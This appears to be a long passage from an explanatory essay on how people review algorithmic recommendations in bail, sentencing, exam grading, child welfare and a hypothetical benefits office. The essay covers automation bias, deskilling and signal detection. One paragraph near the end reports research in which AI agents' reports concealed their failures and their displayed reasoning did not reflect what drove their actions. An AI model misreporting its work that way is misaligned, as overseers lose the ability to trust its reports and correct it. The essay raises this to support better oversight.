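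Judges also differed widely from one another. Some released more than 70% of their low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others almost none. The median judge did so for 37%, and so departed from the default about two times in three. No two judges saw the same defendants, so these figures don't measure noise directly. But the state had already sorted the defendants by risk, so caseloads would have to differ enormously to produce a range this wide.

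Judges' uneven response to the law affected Black and white defendants differently. Albright's data cover 383,080 bail decisions about male defendants by 563 judges between July 2009 and June 2013. Kentucky's score has no item for race, and everyone with the same total got the same recommendation. But after the law, judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk level, and differences in charges and criminal history explained little of the change. For low-risk defendants, differences between judges explained most of it, because judges in counties with a larger white population responded more to the law. For moderate-risk defendants, a racial gap remained even among people who came before the same judge in the same month. Albright treats this as suggestive evidence that judges interpret the same score differently depending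 on the defendant's race.

Judges did still respond to the algorithm. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses the same law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges already had the risk levels before June 2011 and, by Albright's estimate, used them in about 80% of cases. The law added a recommendation for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones, who serve as the comparison group. Lenient decisions rose by 50% for the defendants who now had a recommendation. Some of that rise may have come from judges looking at the risk levels for the first time. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions to the recommendation alone in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

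Albright argues that a recommendation protects the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. To check this, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, so the score gave judges no new information about them. Their chance of a lenient decision still rose by about 15 percentage points. The data end in 2013, so they don't show how much of the effect remained after the later fading.

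A recommendation can therefore change the average decision and leave judges further apart. Suppose two reviewers at the benefits office each award 40% of a certain group of borderline claims, and the algorithm then starts recommending an award for all of them. If one reviewer begins awarding 80% and the other doesn't change, the gap between them grows from zero to 40 percentage points.

From 2002, courts across Virginia scored the risk posed by people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences whom the sentencing guidelines would otherwise send to prison or jail. They aimed to divert the 25% who posed the lowest risk to probation, community sanctions or, for those facing prison, a shorter stay in jail. Among everyone eligible for scoring, the diversion rate went from 34% to 33%. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of low-risk offenders and the most lenient almost 70%, though Stevenson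 and Doleac note that some judges may have had few alternatives to jail in their area.

The recommendations influenced sentencing even though the diversion rate stayed flat. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders who scored just below the cutoff for diversion with those just above it. These groups are nearly alike except for the recommendation, so any jump in outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to it. Offenders just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Total incarceration did not change because more lenient sentences for low scorers were offset by harsher ones for high scorers. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

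Part of the judges' resistance was deliberate. Virginia's score treats youth as a strong sign of risk, while judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. If judges had fully complied, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It actually rose by four. In the published version of the study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, in a way that suggests they had other objectives. An organisation that only counts overrides would mistake a shared policy, such as going easier on 19-year-olds, for inconsistency.

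Other departures are harder to defend. In the courts that responded most to the score, racial disparities in sentencing grew, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

*Judging Risk*, a law review article that draws on studies of judges' decisions and attitudes, describes failure to use such tools consistently as common, so the two states are not unusual. One cause is that most American state judges must win elections or reappointment, and voters notice a released defendant who commits a crime more readily than a harmless one who stays in jail. After New Jersey adopted a risk score as part of a wider bail reform, its jail population fell sharply. Stevenson and Doleac point out that its judges were appointed by governors who supported the reform, but the state made too many changes at once to tell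 how much this mattered.

### One mistake in every case

An organisation can make its decisions uniform by forbidding overrides, but it then applies the algorithm's mistakes uniformly too. Suppose 400 of the benefits office's monthly claims come from households with a child, savings below £1,000 and rent that takes no more than half of their income. All 400 score 4, so the system recommends refusing them. If a careful assessor would pay 300 of these households, then 300 of the office's 500 wrong recommendations result from a single weight, the 2 points for a child.

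Unaided assessors make mistakes of this kind too, but they don't all make the same one. If ten people shared the claims equally and one of them undervalued children as the formula does, that person would wrongly refuse about 30 of these households a month. The other nine may make different mistakes. But a family refused by one assessor can apply again and might get a different one, while the formula will refuse it every time.

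England graded school leavers almost this way in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their exams. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. For all but small classes, its algorithm then ignored the predictions and assigned grades in rank order, based mainly on the school's results in earlier years. An outstanding student at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade was unlikely to get one.

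About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, the EDPS reports, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered disproportionately. Teachers tend to predict generously, so a lower grade was not necessarily wrong. Ofqual wanted national results to be consistent with earlier years, and the algorithm broadly achieved this by tying individual students to the records of earlier students at their school. Outsiders had little chance to object in time. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual wanted the society's experts to sign non-disclosure agreements. Ofqual's own external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

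Software can also make officials reason in the same way without scoring anyone. At the US Social Security Administration, examiners who make the first decision on a disability claim must use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). It takes them screen by screen through the five steps the regulations prescribe, then turns their answers into a standard written explanation. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that the order of the screens and the options on them can prevent reasoning that the regulations allow. If an examiner can't enter an argument, it won't appear in the explanation, so a court reviewing the decision has no reason to ask about it.

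Talbert's main example is a change in eCAT 9.0 that stopped examiners from inadvertently basing a decision on one particular rule. The change may well have prevented mistakes, but Talbert objects that the agency made it by reconfiguring software, without amending the regulation. The article shows how a tool could narrow officials' reasoning, but it gives no figures for eCAT's effect on decisions.

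Better evidence comes from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains people for immigration offences. After ICE removed "release" from the options its risk tool could recommend, officers released half as many people, according to a 2024 study by Hausman that Albright cites. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the missing option may not explain the whole decrease.

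An organisation might use several different models to try to avoid shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested how different such models are in scientific peer review. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the papers' original human reviewers and from three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. About a quarter of the issues the models raised were ones no human had mentioned.

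But the models tended to raise the same issues as each other. The overlap between two AI reviewers of the same paper was 21.0%, compared with 3.1% between two humans, even though the three models come from three different companies. Some of the difference may be due to the researchers telling the models to make at most five criticisms, while human reviews contained 8.8 on average. Models with so few to make might all choose the most prominent problems, although shorter lists also leave fewer chances for a match.

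Overlap matters because it reduces what a second reviewer adds. One reviewer at the benefits office misses 200 of the 500 wrong recommendations. If a second reviewer had the same hit rate and their misses were unrelated to the first one's, they would catch 60% of those 200 and let 80 through. If they missed exactly the same ones, all 200 would get through. Kim and colleagues measured overlap in the problems that reviewers raised, not in the ones they missed, so their figures don't show how many wrong recommendations, between 80 and 200, a pair of models would let through.

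### When one change can fix every case

Shared errors are easier to correct than scattered ones because a single change can remove them everywhere. If the benefits office raises the weight for a child from 2 to 3, all 400 households in the example score 5, the system recommends an award, and the 300 wrong refusals disappear at once. Persuading ten assessors to change their habits would take longer, and some might return to their old ones, as Kentucky's judges did.

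Even this correction introduces new errors, because the 100 households that the office was right to refuse now score 5 as well. Wrong recommendations therefore fall from 500 to 300 rather than to 200. The change affects nobody else, since the extra point takes no other combination of facts across the threshold. The office would have to collect another fact, such as medical bills, to tell the 300 households from the 100.

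A reviewer who sees one refusal at a time may not notice the error, but the pattern is much clearer in the office's combined records. At the usual hit and false alarm rates, reviewers would flag 185 of the 400 claims (46%), compared with less than 8% of all claims. Managers would see this group stand out within a month if they sorted the flagged claims by household type. If they only corrected the flagged claims one by one, they would repeat the same corrections every month and miss another 120 wrong refusals each time.

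Override records can reveal faults in a score only if reviewers flag claims because of something in the file. In Kentucky and Virginia, a count of overrides would have included both those that responded to faults in the score and those that reflected judges' own views on bail and youth. If reviewers simply follow the score, its faults will not appear in the records.

Ofqual's problem was easy to see because hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning, and their schools could compare them with the teachers' predictions. Four days later, the government abandoned the calculated grades and let students have their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. The benefits office's mistakes are harder to see because each family it refuses gets a letter about its own claim and doesn't know that the office wrongly refused 299 other families that month.

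How easily an error can be corrected also depends on the form of the algorithm. In a points score, anyone can find the weight for a child and change it. A learned model may have no single weight for a child, so engineers would have to retrain it and then check that the new version hadn't moved the errors to another group. With either system, a correction changes only future decisions. The office can reopen old claims and pay what it owes, but a family that lost its home before the correction will not get it back.

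## Why checking a recommendation is a different task from making an assessment

An assessor working unaided has to decide whether a claimant's household is in hardship. A reviewer who opens the same file and sees the algorithm's recommendation, "4, refuse", has to decide that too, and also has to work out how far to trust the 4. Although the reviewer has this extra question to answer, the benefits office allows 15 minutes for a review and 60 for an assessment, as if review were a shorter version of the same task.

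### What the reviewer has to establish

One claimant spends 45% of her income on rent, has a child and has almost no savings. She scores 4, one point short of an award.

The inputs may be wrong. If the clerk left a service charge out of her rent and the true share is 52%, her score should be 7. A score of 4 doesn't look odd, so the reviewer can discover the error only by checking the tenancy agreement.

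The reviewer also needs to know which facts the score already includes. A bank statement showing an empty savings account is no reason to depart from the recommendation, because the claimant has already received 2 points for it. A stack of medical bills may well be a reason, because the formula doesn't count them. A reviewer who doesn't know the formula can't tell which of these documents adds new information.

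A reviewer also needs to know whether the case resembles the ones the designers had in mind. If the policy staff who wrote the formula were thinking of people with a regular wage, a self-employed claimant might pass or fail the rent test depending on which month's income the clerk used. With a trained model, the reviewer would need to know whose records the developers trained it on. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of a risk score for reports of child abuse and neglect in Douglas County, Colorado. The score's developers used records from the Denver metropolitan area but left out Douglas County. The score may work well there, but a caseworker who doesn't know about the omission has no reason to wonder whether local families are different.

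Even an accurate score may measure something other than what the law requires the benefits office to assess. The office's test is hardship, and a model that predicted evictions very well would still give a low score to a family that pays the rent by skipping meals.

An unaided assessor also has to get the rent right and apply the scheme's test. The other questions arise only because there is a score, so the reviewer also has to answer them in the time saved on assessment.

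### Counting the same fact twice

Suppose the benefits office revises its formula so that a claimant who missed a deadline for sending in documents loses 2 points. The score is now S = 3r + 2c + 2s − 2d, where d is 1 if the claimant missed a deadline. A claimant who has high rent, a child and almost no savings but sent her payslips late scores 3 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 5, and the system recommends an award.

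The reviewer sees the 5, notices the late payslips and thinks the score is too high. If he takes off 2 points for them, he arrives at 3 and refuses the claim. She has now lost 4 points instead of 2 for missing the deadline, and the reviewer believes he has corrected an oversight.

The same mistake distorts probabilities. Suppose 10% of claimants don't qualify, so the odds of not qualifying are 1 to 9, and missed deadlines are three times as common among them as among everyone else. For a claimant who missed a deadline, the odds become 3 to 9, or a 25% chance that she doesn't qualify. If a reviewer receives this 25% and allows for the deadline again, the odds triple to 9 to 9, or a 50% chance.

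Not adjusting can be just as wrong, if the reviewer assumes that the score includes something it leaves out:

| | Score includes the fact | Score leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer adjusts for it | Counted twice | Counted once |
| Reviewer doesn't adjust | Counted once | Not counted |

A reviewer can't tell which column applies by reading the file carefully, and it may be neither, because facts overlap. Households with almost no savings are more likely to pay overdraft fees, so a reviewer who adds points for the fees on top of the points for low savings counts some of the same poverty twice, even though the formula has no item for overdrafts. A reviewer might work this out for a score with three or four inputs, but the Douglas County score draws on 460.

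Caseworkers in Douglas County had trouble keeping track of what their score took into account. It uses records of earlier contact with child welfare services and of public benefits, but not parents' criminal records. The caseworkers saw all of these records on their screens, and Eiermann and colleagues found that their discussions largely lost the distinction between what the score used and what it left out. They expected high scores for parents with criminal histories. A caseworker who marks down a high score because of the father's old conviction is correcting for information the model didn't use.

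The researchers could observe this unusually directly because they had transcripts of meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports. The county randomly assigned some teams to see the score, and told them to look at it only after they had formed a first opinion. The caseworkers had three hours of training, which covered the kinds of records behind the score, but some admitted that they hadn't read the material or didn't know what went into the score. Nobody questioned a score that matched their own opinion, and when the two differed, caseworkers usually supposed that the score gave too much weight to history or to one factor such as alcohol. Some of these explanations may have been right, but the teams couldn't test them. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. They studied one county soon after it introduced the tool, and caseworkers who knew the tool better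 might have used it differently.

### What call workers in Allegheny County knew

The best evidence on what reviewers can contribute comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has used a similar score since August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses county records to produce a score from 1 to 20. When the score for a child's predicted risk of being placed in care outside the home reaches 18, the system marks the report as a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

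For a time, the tool gave staff wrong scores because faulty database queries returned zeros for some events on a family's record, and because details such as the alleged perpetrator's identity sometimes changed later. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores staff saw and what they did. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

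Staff often acted as if they had seen the right score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. The results supported their decisions, as caseworkers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low and for 15% of the others. Even when the displayed score for the risk of placement was more than 12 points too low, staff were as likely to investigate these high-risk families as they were when the mandatory label appeared.

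Staff did less well when scores were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. This may be partly because overruling the label required a supervisor's approval, which made a mistaken label harder to overrule than a mistaken low score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give two likely reasons for the good results. Staff could still see the original records, including correct versions of the ones the tool had misread, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The fault was therefore a fairly easy test of review, since anyone with the records could find the errors in the inputs. If the model had instead given too much weight to an accurate fact, checking the records would not have revealed the mistake.

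Staff may not have noticed the errors. Someone who relied on the phone call and the records, and paid little attention to the score, would have produced much the same pattern. But staff didn't ignore the score completely, since they investigated 58% of the highest-risk reports before they had the tool and 71% afterwards.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* gives examples of this outside knowledge. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) watched and interviewed nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. One report scored high, apparently mainly because of the father's history, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Another scored low because the records did not show that a worrying relative was staying with the family. Several families scored high after many earlier reports, which the screeners thought came from separated parents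 reporting each other. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary of related research, quotes a worker who thought a ten-year-old prison term had "nothing to do with what's going on today". It credits workers with reducing the racial disparities in the tool's output.

Kawakami and colleagues found that most of the same people had used the score for years without learning which facts it included or how much each one counted. The county publishes a good deal about the tool on the web but deliberately told its own staff little, because it feared they would change what they entered to get the score they wanted.

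So the staff experimented. They bet on what a score would be before they ran it. They left a relative out of the calculation, then put the relative back and compared the results. Much of what they learned was right, including that repeated reports raise the score. Knowing this gave them a good reason to discount a high score in a custody dispute.

Staff were wrong about some of the ways the model worked. One screener told the researchers that the allegations did not affect the score, then reran a score with new allegations and saw it rise. Staff also believed that the score rose with the number of people named in a report. This is true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowers it. A screener who discounts the score of a family with five children, thinking the model raised it because of the family's size, may be repeating an adjustment the model has already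 made. One worker compared using the tool to religious faith. A supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the inputs.

Secrecy didn't clearly achieve its purpose either. One worker, who believed that the type of allegation affected the score, said they didn't want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them. The policy left workers to guess at the formula, but they could still adjust their inputs based on those guesses.

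Knowing the formula would not have settled every disagreement. Staff saw their job as making sure a child was safe now, while the tool predicts events over the next two years. The county intended the tool's longer view to supplement the workers' own, but the workers weren't sure how to combine the two. One screener objected that a family's risk of losing a child within two years partly depends on the county, because only the county can remove the child. An investigation could therefore help bring about the outcome the score predicts.

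### Losing the practice that review depends on

In the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, hotline staff had experience of deciding without a score. That was already changing by the time Kawakami and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners, four of whom said they had never done the job without one.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, foresaw the problem in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. Designers automate what they know how to automate, and operators keep whatever is left. That usually means watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong. Both require an understanding of the process, which people build by running it and seeing what happens. Operators who mostly watch get little of that experience. When they have to take over, the situation is likely to be unusual, so they need more skill than average despite having had less practice.

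Bainbridge argued that classroom teaching doesn't replace practice, because people neither fully understand nor remember theory they don't get to use. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on the skills they learned when they ran it by hand, but their successors never had those skills. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training.

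When an employer installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the staff do, even training can't enable the staff to tell which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called checking such a computer "an impossible task". The argument is strongest where the staff and the computer work from the same information. In Allegheny County they did not, and staff could use facts from a phone call to correct a score without being better than the model at weighing records.

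Some of the paper applies only to machinery. A plant operator may have minutes to work out what has gone wrong, while a claimant's file stays the same until the reviewer has read it. The paper's point about losing practice applies more readily to benefits claims. Suppose an assessor at the benefits office spends 125 hours a month on claims. Unaided, she completes 125 full assessments. With the algorithm, each claim takes 15 minutes of review plus an average of 4.65 minutes of reassessment, so she reviews about 382 claims and fully assesses about 30 of them. Somebody has flagged all 30, so she no longer works through an ordinary claim from start to finish. Most of the 30 are false alarms. If the office eliminated false alarms, she would do only 13 full assessments a month.

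There is only indirect evidence on whether 30 a month is enough to keep an assessor competent. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. They looked only at examinations that the doctors carried out without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study did not randomise patients, so a change in workload or in who came for examination could account for some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a different skill from assessing a file.

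Bainbridge's second generation are people who never had the skill. In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a test afterwards, those who had learned with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is the part of the job closest to review. The experiment covered only one short learning session, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last.

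Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research linking long use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and lost skills. This research is consistent with Bainbridge's prediction, but it is varied, and includes programmers' accounts of their own work and brain measurements of people writing essays. None of it follows benefits assessors over several years, so the case that their skills will decline still rests mainly on Bainbridge's reasoning.

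### Whether explanations make checking easier

Reviewers who see only a number may struggle to check it, but adding an explanation has mostly not helped in experiments. Researchers compare participants who receive an explanation with those who receive only the answer, and measure over-reliance, which is how often people accept a recommendation that is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that in earlier studies explanations generally made no difference to over-reliance or increased it. In some of those studies, explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

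Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations in earlier experiments had taken too much effort to check. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage of text, and reading the AI's explanation was about as much work as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI listed its estimate for each ingredient. Checking the list meant estimating the calories in each ingredient, which was the original task. If checking an answer takes as much effort as doing the work, people will sometimes accept the answer without checking it.

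Five studies tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain from it. The 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance, as in earlier research. On harder mazes, people who received an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who received only the AI's choice. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more, and so did a larger payment for a correct answer. The participants behaved as if they were making this trade-off.

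A maze is close to the ideal case for checking a recommendation, because following a route takes much less work than finding one and anybody can see when it runs into a wall. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue more generally that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, so showing how the AI reached the answer is not enough. They also think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes.

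In the benefits office, a breakdown such as "rent 0, child 2, savings 2" takes seconds to read. It shows which facts the score includes, so the reviewer can check the addition and avoid counting a fact twice. It does not show whether the rent figure is right. If finding and reading the document behind each fact takes eight minutes, checking all three takes 24, and the reviewer has 15. If the breakdown links each fact to the relevant page and this cuts the time to three minutes per fact, the reviewer can check all three in nine minutes and use the other six to look for anything the formula omits.

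A prediction is harder to verify than a rent payment. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, whose answer people could in principle find out now, from prognostic tasks, whose answer lies in the future. No explanation lets a hotline worker confirm that a child will be in care in two years' time. The worker can verify the records behind the forecast but has to rely on the model's track record for the rest.

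An explanation can draw attention away from the evidence. Allegheny County's tool gave only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if it had also displayed its inputs, workers might have spotted the false zeros. They think it equally possible that workers would have trusted the list of inputs and stopped opening the original records, which had helped them avoid the tool's errors.

Newer work with language models fits the same pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with a model's help. When the model explained its answer, people relied on it more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Unlike a smooth explanation, which mainly gives readers a reason to agree, sources and contradictions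 give them something to check.

Experts without such help may end up redoing the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 student answers that a language model had graded, a sample solution, and 20 minutes to check the grades, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to recheck every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades or, once they understood the AI's weaknesses, looking for points it had wrongly awarded. One of their main requests was for more insight into how the AI had reached its grades. These were workshops for designing better software, so they show how experts approached the task but not how many mistakes each approach would catch.

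Redoing the work can make the result worse. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

### Long and fluent outputs

A score is short, and a reviewer can at least list its inputs. A language model's output may run to pages, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that there is often no single correct text to compare it with. Models also sometimes invent facts and present them as confidently as true ones. People tend to take fluent writing as a sign of accuracy, and some take citations that way too, although a source helps a reviewer only if somebody opens it.

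Suppose the benefits office replaces its score with a half-page summary of the claimant's file, with 20 statements of fact. If the summary has no references, like those in the asylum pilots, a reviewer might need two minutes to trace each statement, or 40 minutes in total. If each statement has a link to the right page, the reviewer might need 30 seconds for each, or ten minutes in total. But the links don't lead to anything the model left out, such as the medical bills. The reviewer will find those only by reading the file, which takes 45 minutes a claim.

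When an agent prepares a recommendation, the reviewer has to check a record of its actions as well as the text. An agent is an AI system that works towards a goal by taking a series of steps, such as searching databases, opening documents and sending messages, without a person directing each one. If an agent prepares the hardship claim, the reviewer has to check whether it searched for the right person, whether it opened all the bank statements and whether it contacted the landlord when it should have asked first. A mistake in an early step carries through to everything after it. For example, an agent that retrieves the records of another claimant with the same name can produce a summary in which every statement matches its source but describes the wrong person.

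Reviewers can't safely rely on an agent's own account of its work instead of checking the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures, and in which the reasoning they displayed was not what had determined their actions. Faced with so much material to review, even some experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable description of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

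Bainbridge proposed that computers that decide too quickly for anyone to follow should instead use methods, criteria and a pace that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. For the benefits office, this might mean an agent that stops after collecting the documents, shows the reviewer what it found and waits before writing anything. The reviewer could then notice within a minute that the bank statements belong to a different claimant, but the agent would have to wait for the reviewer on every claim.

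## Why reviewers miss errors and overturn correct recommendations

A reviewer can accept a wrong recommendation or question a correct one. Each month, the benefits office's reviewers let 200 wrong recommendations through and flag 475 correct ones. Reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. If a manager tells staff to be more suspicious, they will catch more errors but also question more correct recommendations, because they are no better at distinguishing the two.

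### The reviewer as a detector

Signal detection theory can measure how well a reviewer tells wrong recommendations from correct ones, separately from how readily the reviewer flags them. Researchers developed it in the 1950s, partly to study radar operators, who had to decide whether a faint mark on a screen was an aircraft. Similarly, a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about the recommendation on each claim. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some look ordinary, and some correct ones look odd. The reviewer flags a claim when the suspicion passes a certain cutoff.

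In this theory, sensitivity is how much more suspicious wrong recommendations look to the reviewer than correct ones. (In the breast screening results, the same word meant a hit rate.) The tendency to flag depends on where the reviewer sets the cutoff. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for wrong and correct recommendations, sensitivity is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

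The function z converts a share into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of the curve. With the office's hit rate of 60% and false alarm rate of 5%, d′ is 0.253 − (−1.645), or about 1.9. A reviewer who flagged claims at random would have equal hit and false alarm rates, and therefore a d′ of zero.

The table shows what happens if the office's reviewers keep the same sensitivity but change their tendency to flag. The last column applies only if the office reverses every flagged recommendation without reassessing the claim.

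| Tendency to flag | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct ones flagged | Wrong results if all flags are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33% | 1% | 167 | 333 | 95 | 428 |
| As now | 60% | 5% | 300 | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| High | 73% | 10% | 366 | 134 | 950 | 1,084 |

If the office reverses every flagged recommendation without reassessing the claim, the reviewers who flag least do best, and only they bring errors below the 500 the office would have without review. If the office reassesses flagged claims in full, the reviewers who flag most let the fewest errors through, but they also create more work. Moving from the present tendency to flag to the high one adds 541 hours a month and catches 66 more errors, or about eight hours per additional error caught. How readily reviewers should flag therefore depends on what the office does with a flag,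 which they may not know.

### When reversing every flag makes things worse

Only 300 of the office's 775 flags, or 39%, are right. That is why reversing all of them raises the number of wrong results from 500 to 675. The general condition follows from comparing the share of wrong results with and without review. Call the error rate e, the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F. Without review, the share of wrong results is e. If the office reverses every flag, it is:

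e(1 − H) + (1 − e)F

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the correct recommendations that they spoil. Review helps only if the total is smaller than e, which simplifies to:

H ÷ F > (1 − e) ÷ e

At an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19, because there are 19 correct recommendations for each wrong one. The left-hand side is 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12, so review fails the test. To pass, more than half of the flags would have to be right, which happens with these reviewers only if the algorithm is wrong more than 7.7% of the time.

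A better algorithm is harder to improve on. If engineers cut the error rate to 1%, the office would have 100 wrong recommendations a month, and reversals would reduce errors only if the reviewers' hit rate were more than 99 times their false alarm rate. Reviewers with the same hit and false alarm rates would catch 60 errors and flag 495 correct recommendations, so only 11% of their flags would be right. Reversing all the flagged recommendations would leave 535 wrong results, more than five times as many as without review. Fully reassessing them instead would leave only 40 errors, but the office would spend 495 of its 555 reassessment hours confirming correct recommendations.

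The condition weights all mistakes equally, but the benefits office may consider some worse than others. Suppose that it considers wrongly refusing a family twice as bad as wrongly paying one, and that the same rates apply to refusals and awards. The required ratio for reversing refusals is then half of 19, or 9.5, which the reviewers' 12 exceeds. For reversing awards, the required ratio doubles from 19 to 38. The office could therefore reasonably let reviewers change a refusal to an award on suspicion alone, but not an award to a refusal.

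### What rare errors do to attention

These calculations assume that reviewers behave the same way however often the algorithm is wrong, but experiments on visual search suggest that they miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in X-rays of bags. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%. Later experiments by Wolfe and others found that false alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests that people had become more reluctant to report a tool rather than lost the ability to recognise one.

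The same thing happens to professionals at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into a clinic's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer.

Filtering out the easy cases first doesn't necessarily help reviewers much. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe's estimate that about 0.4% of women screened in North America have breast cancer. If software removed half of the cases without missing any cancers, the share would rise only to 0.8%, and radiologists would still rarely see a cancer.

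A claims reviewer has the same reason to stop expecting errors as someone doing visual search, though the tasks differ. A full-time reviewer at the office handles roughly 400 claims a month, which would include about 20 wrong recommendations at a 5% error rate and four at 1%. If reviewers responded to the lower error rate by adopting the table's low tendency to flag, they would miss 67 of the 100 remaining errors instead of 40. The better algorithm would still reduce missed errors from 200 to 67.

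Reviewers also become harder to motivate. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that as AI systems make fewer errors, organisations have to spend more to keep people vigilant. Suppose five more minutes on each claim would raise the share of errors the office catches from 60% to 80%. At a 5% error rate, the office would catch one more error per 100 claims, so each extra catch would take about eight hours of work. At a 1% error rate, it would take about 42 hours. Reviewers who skip the extra check will almost never see any harm result, and are more likely to hear complaints about being slow.

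### Following a recommendation that is wrong

A reviewer who agrees with an algorithm that is right 95% of the time is usually right too, so frequent agreement doesn't prove automation bias. Researchers detect it by making some recommendations wrong on purpose and counting how many people follow them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to standard BI-RADS categories, which describe how likely a finding is to be cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

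| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

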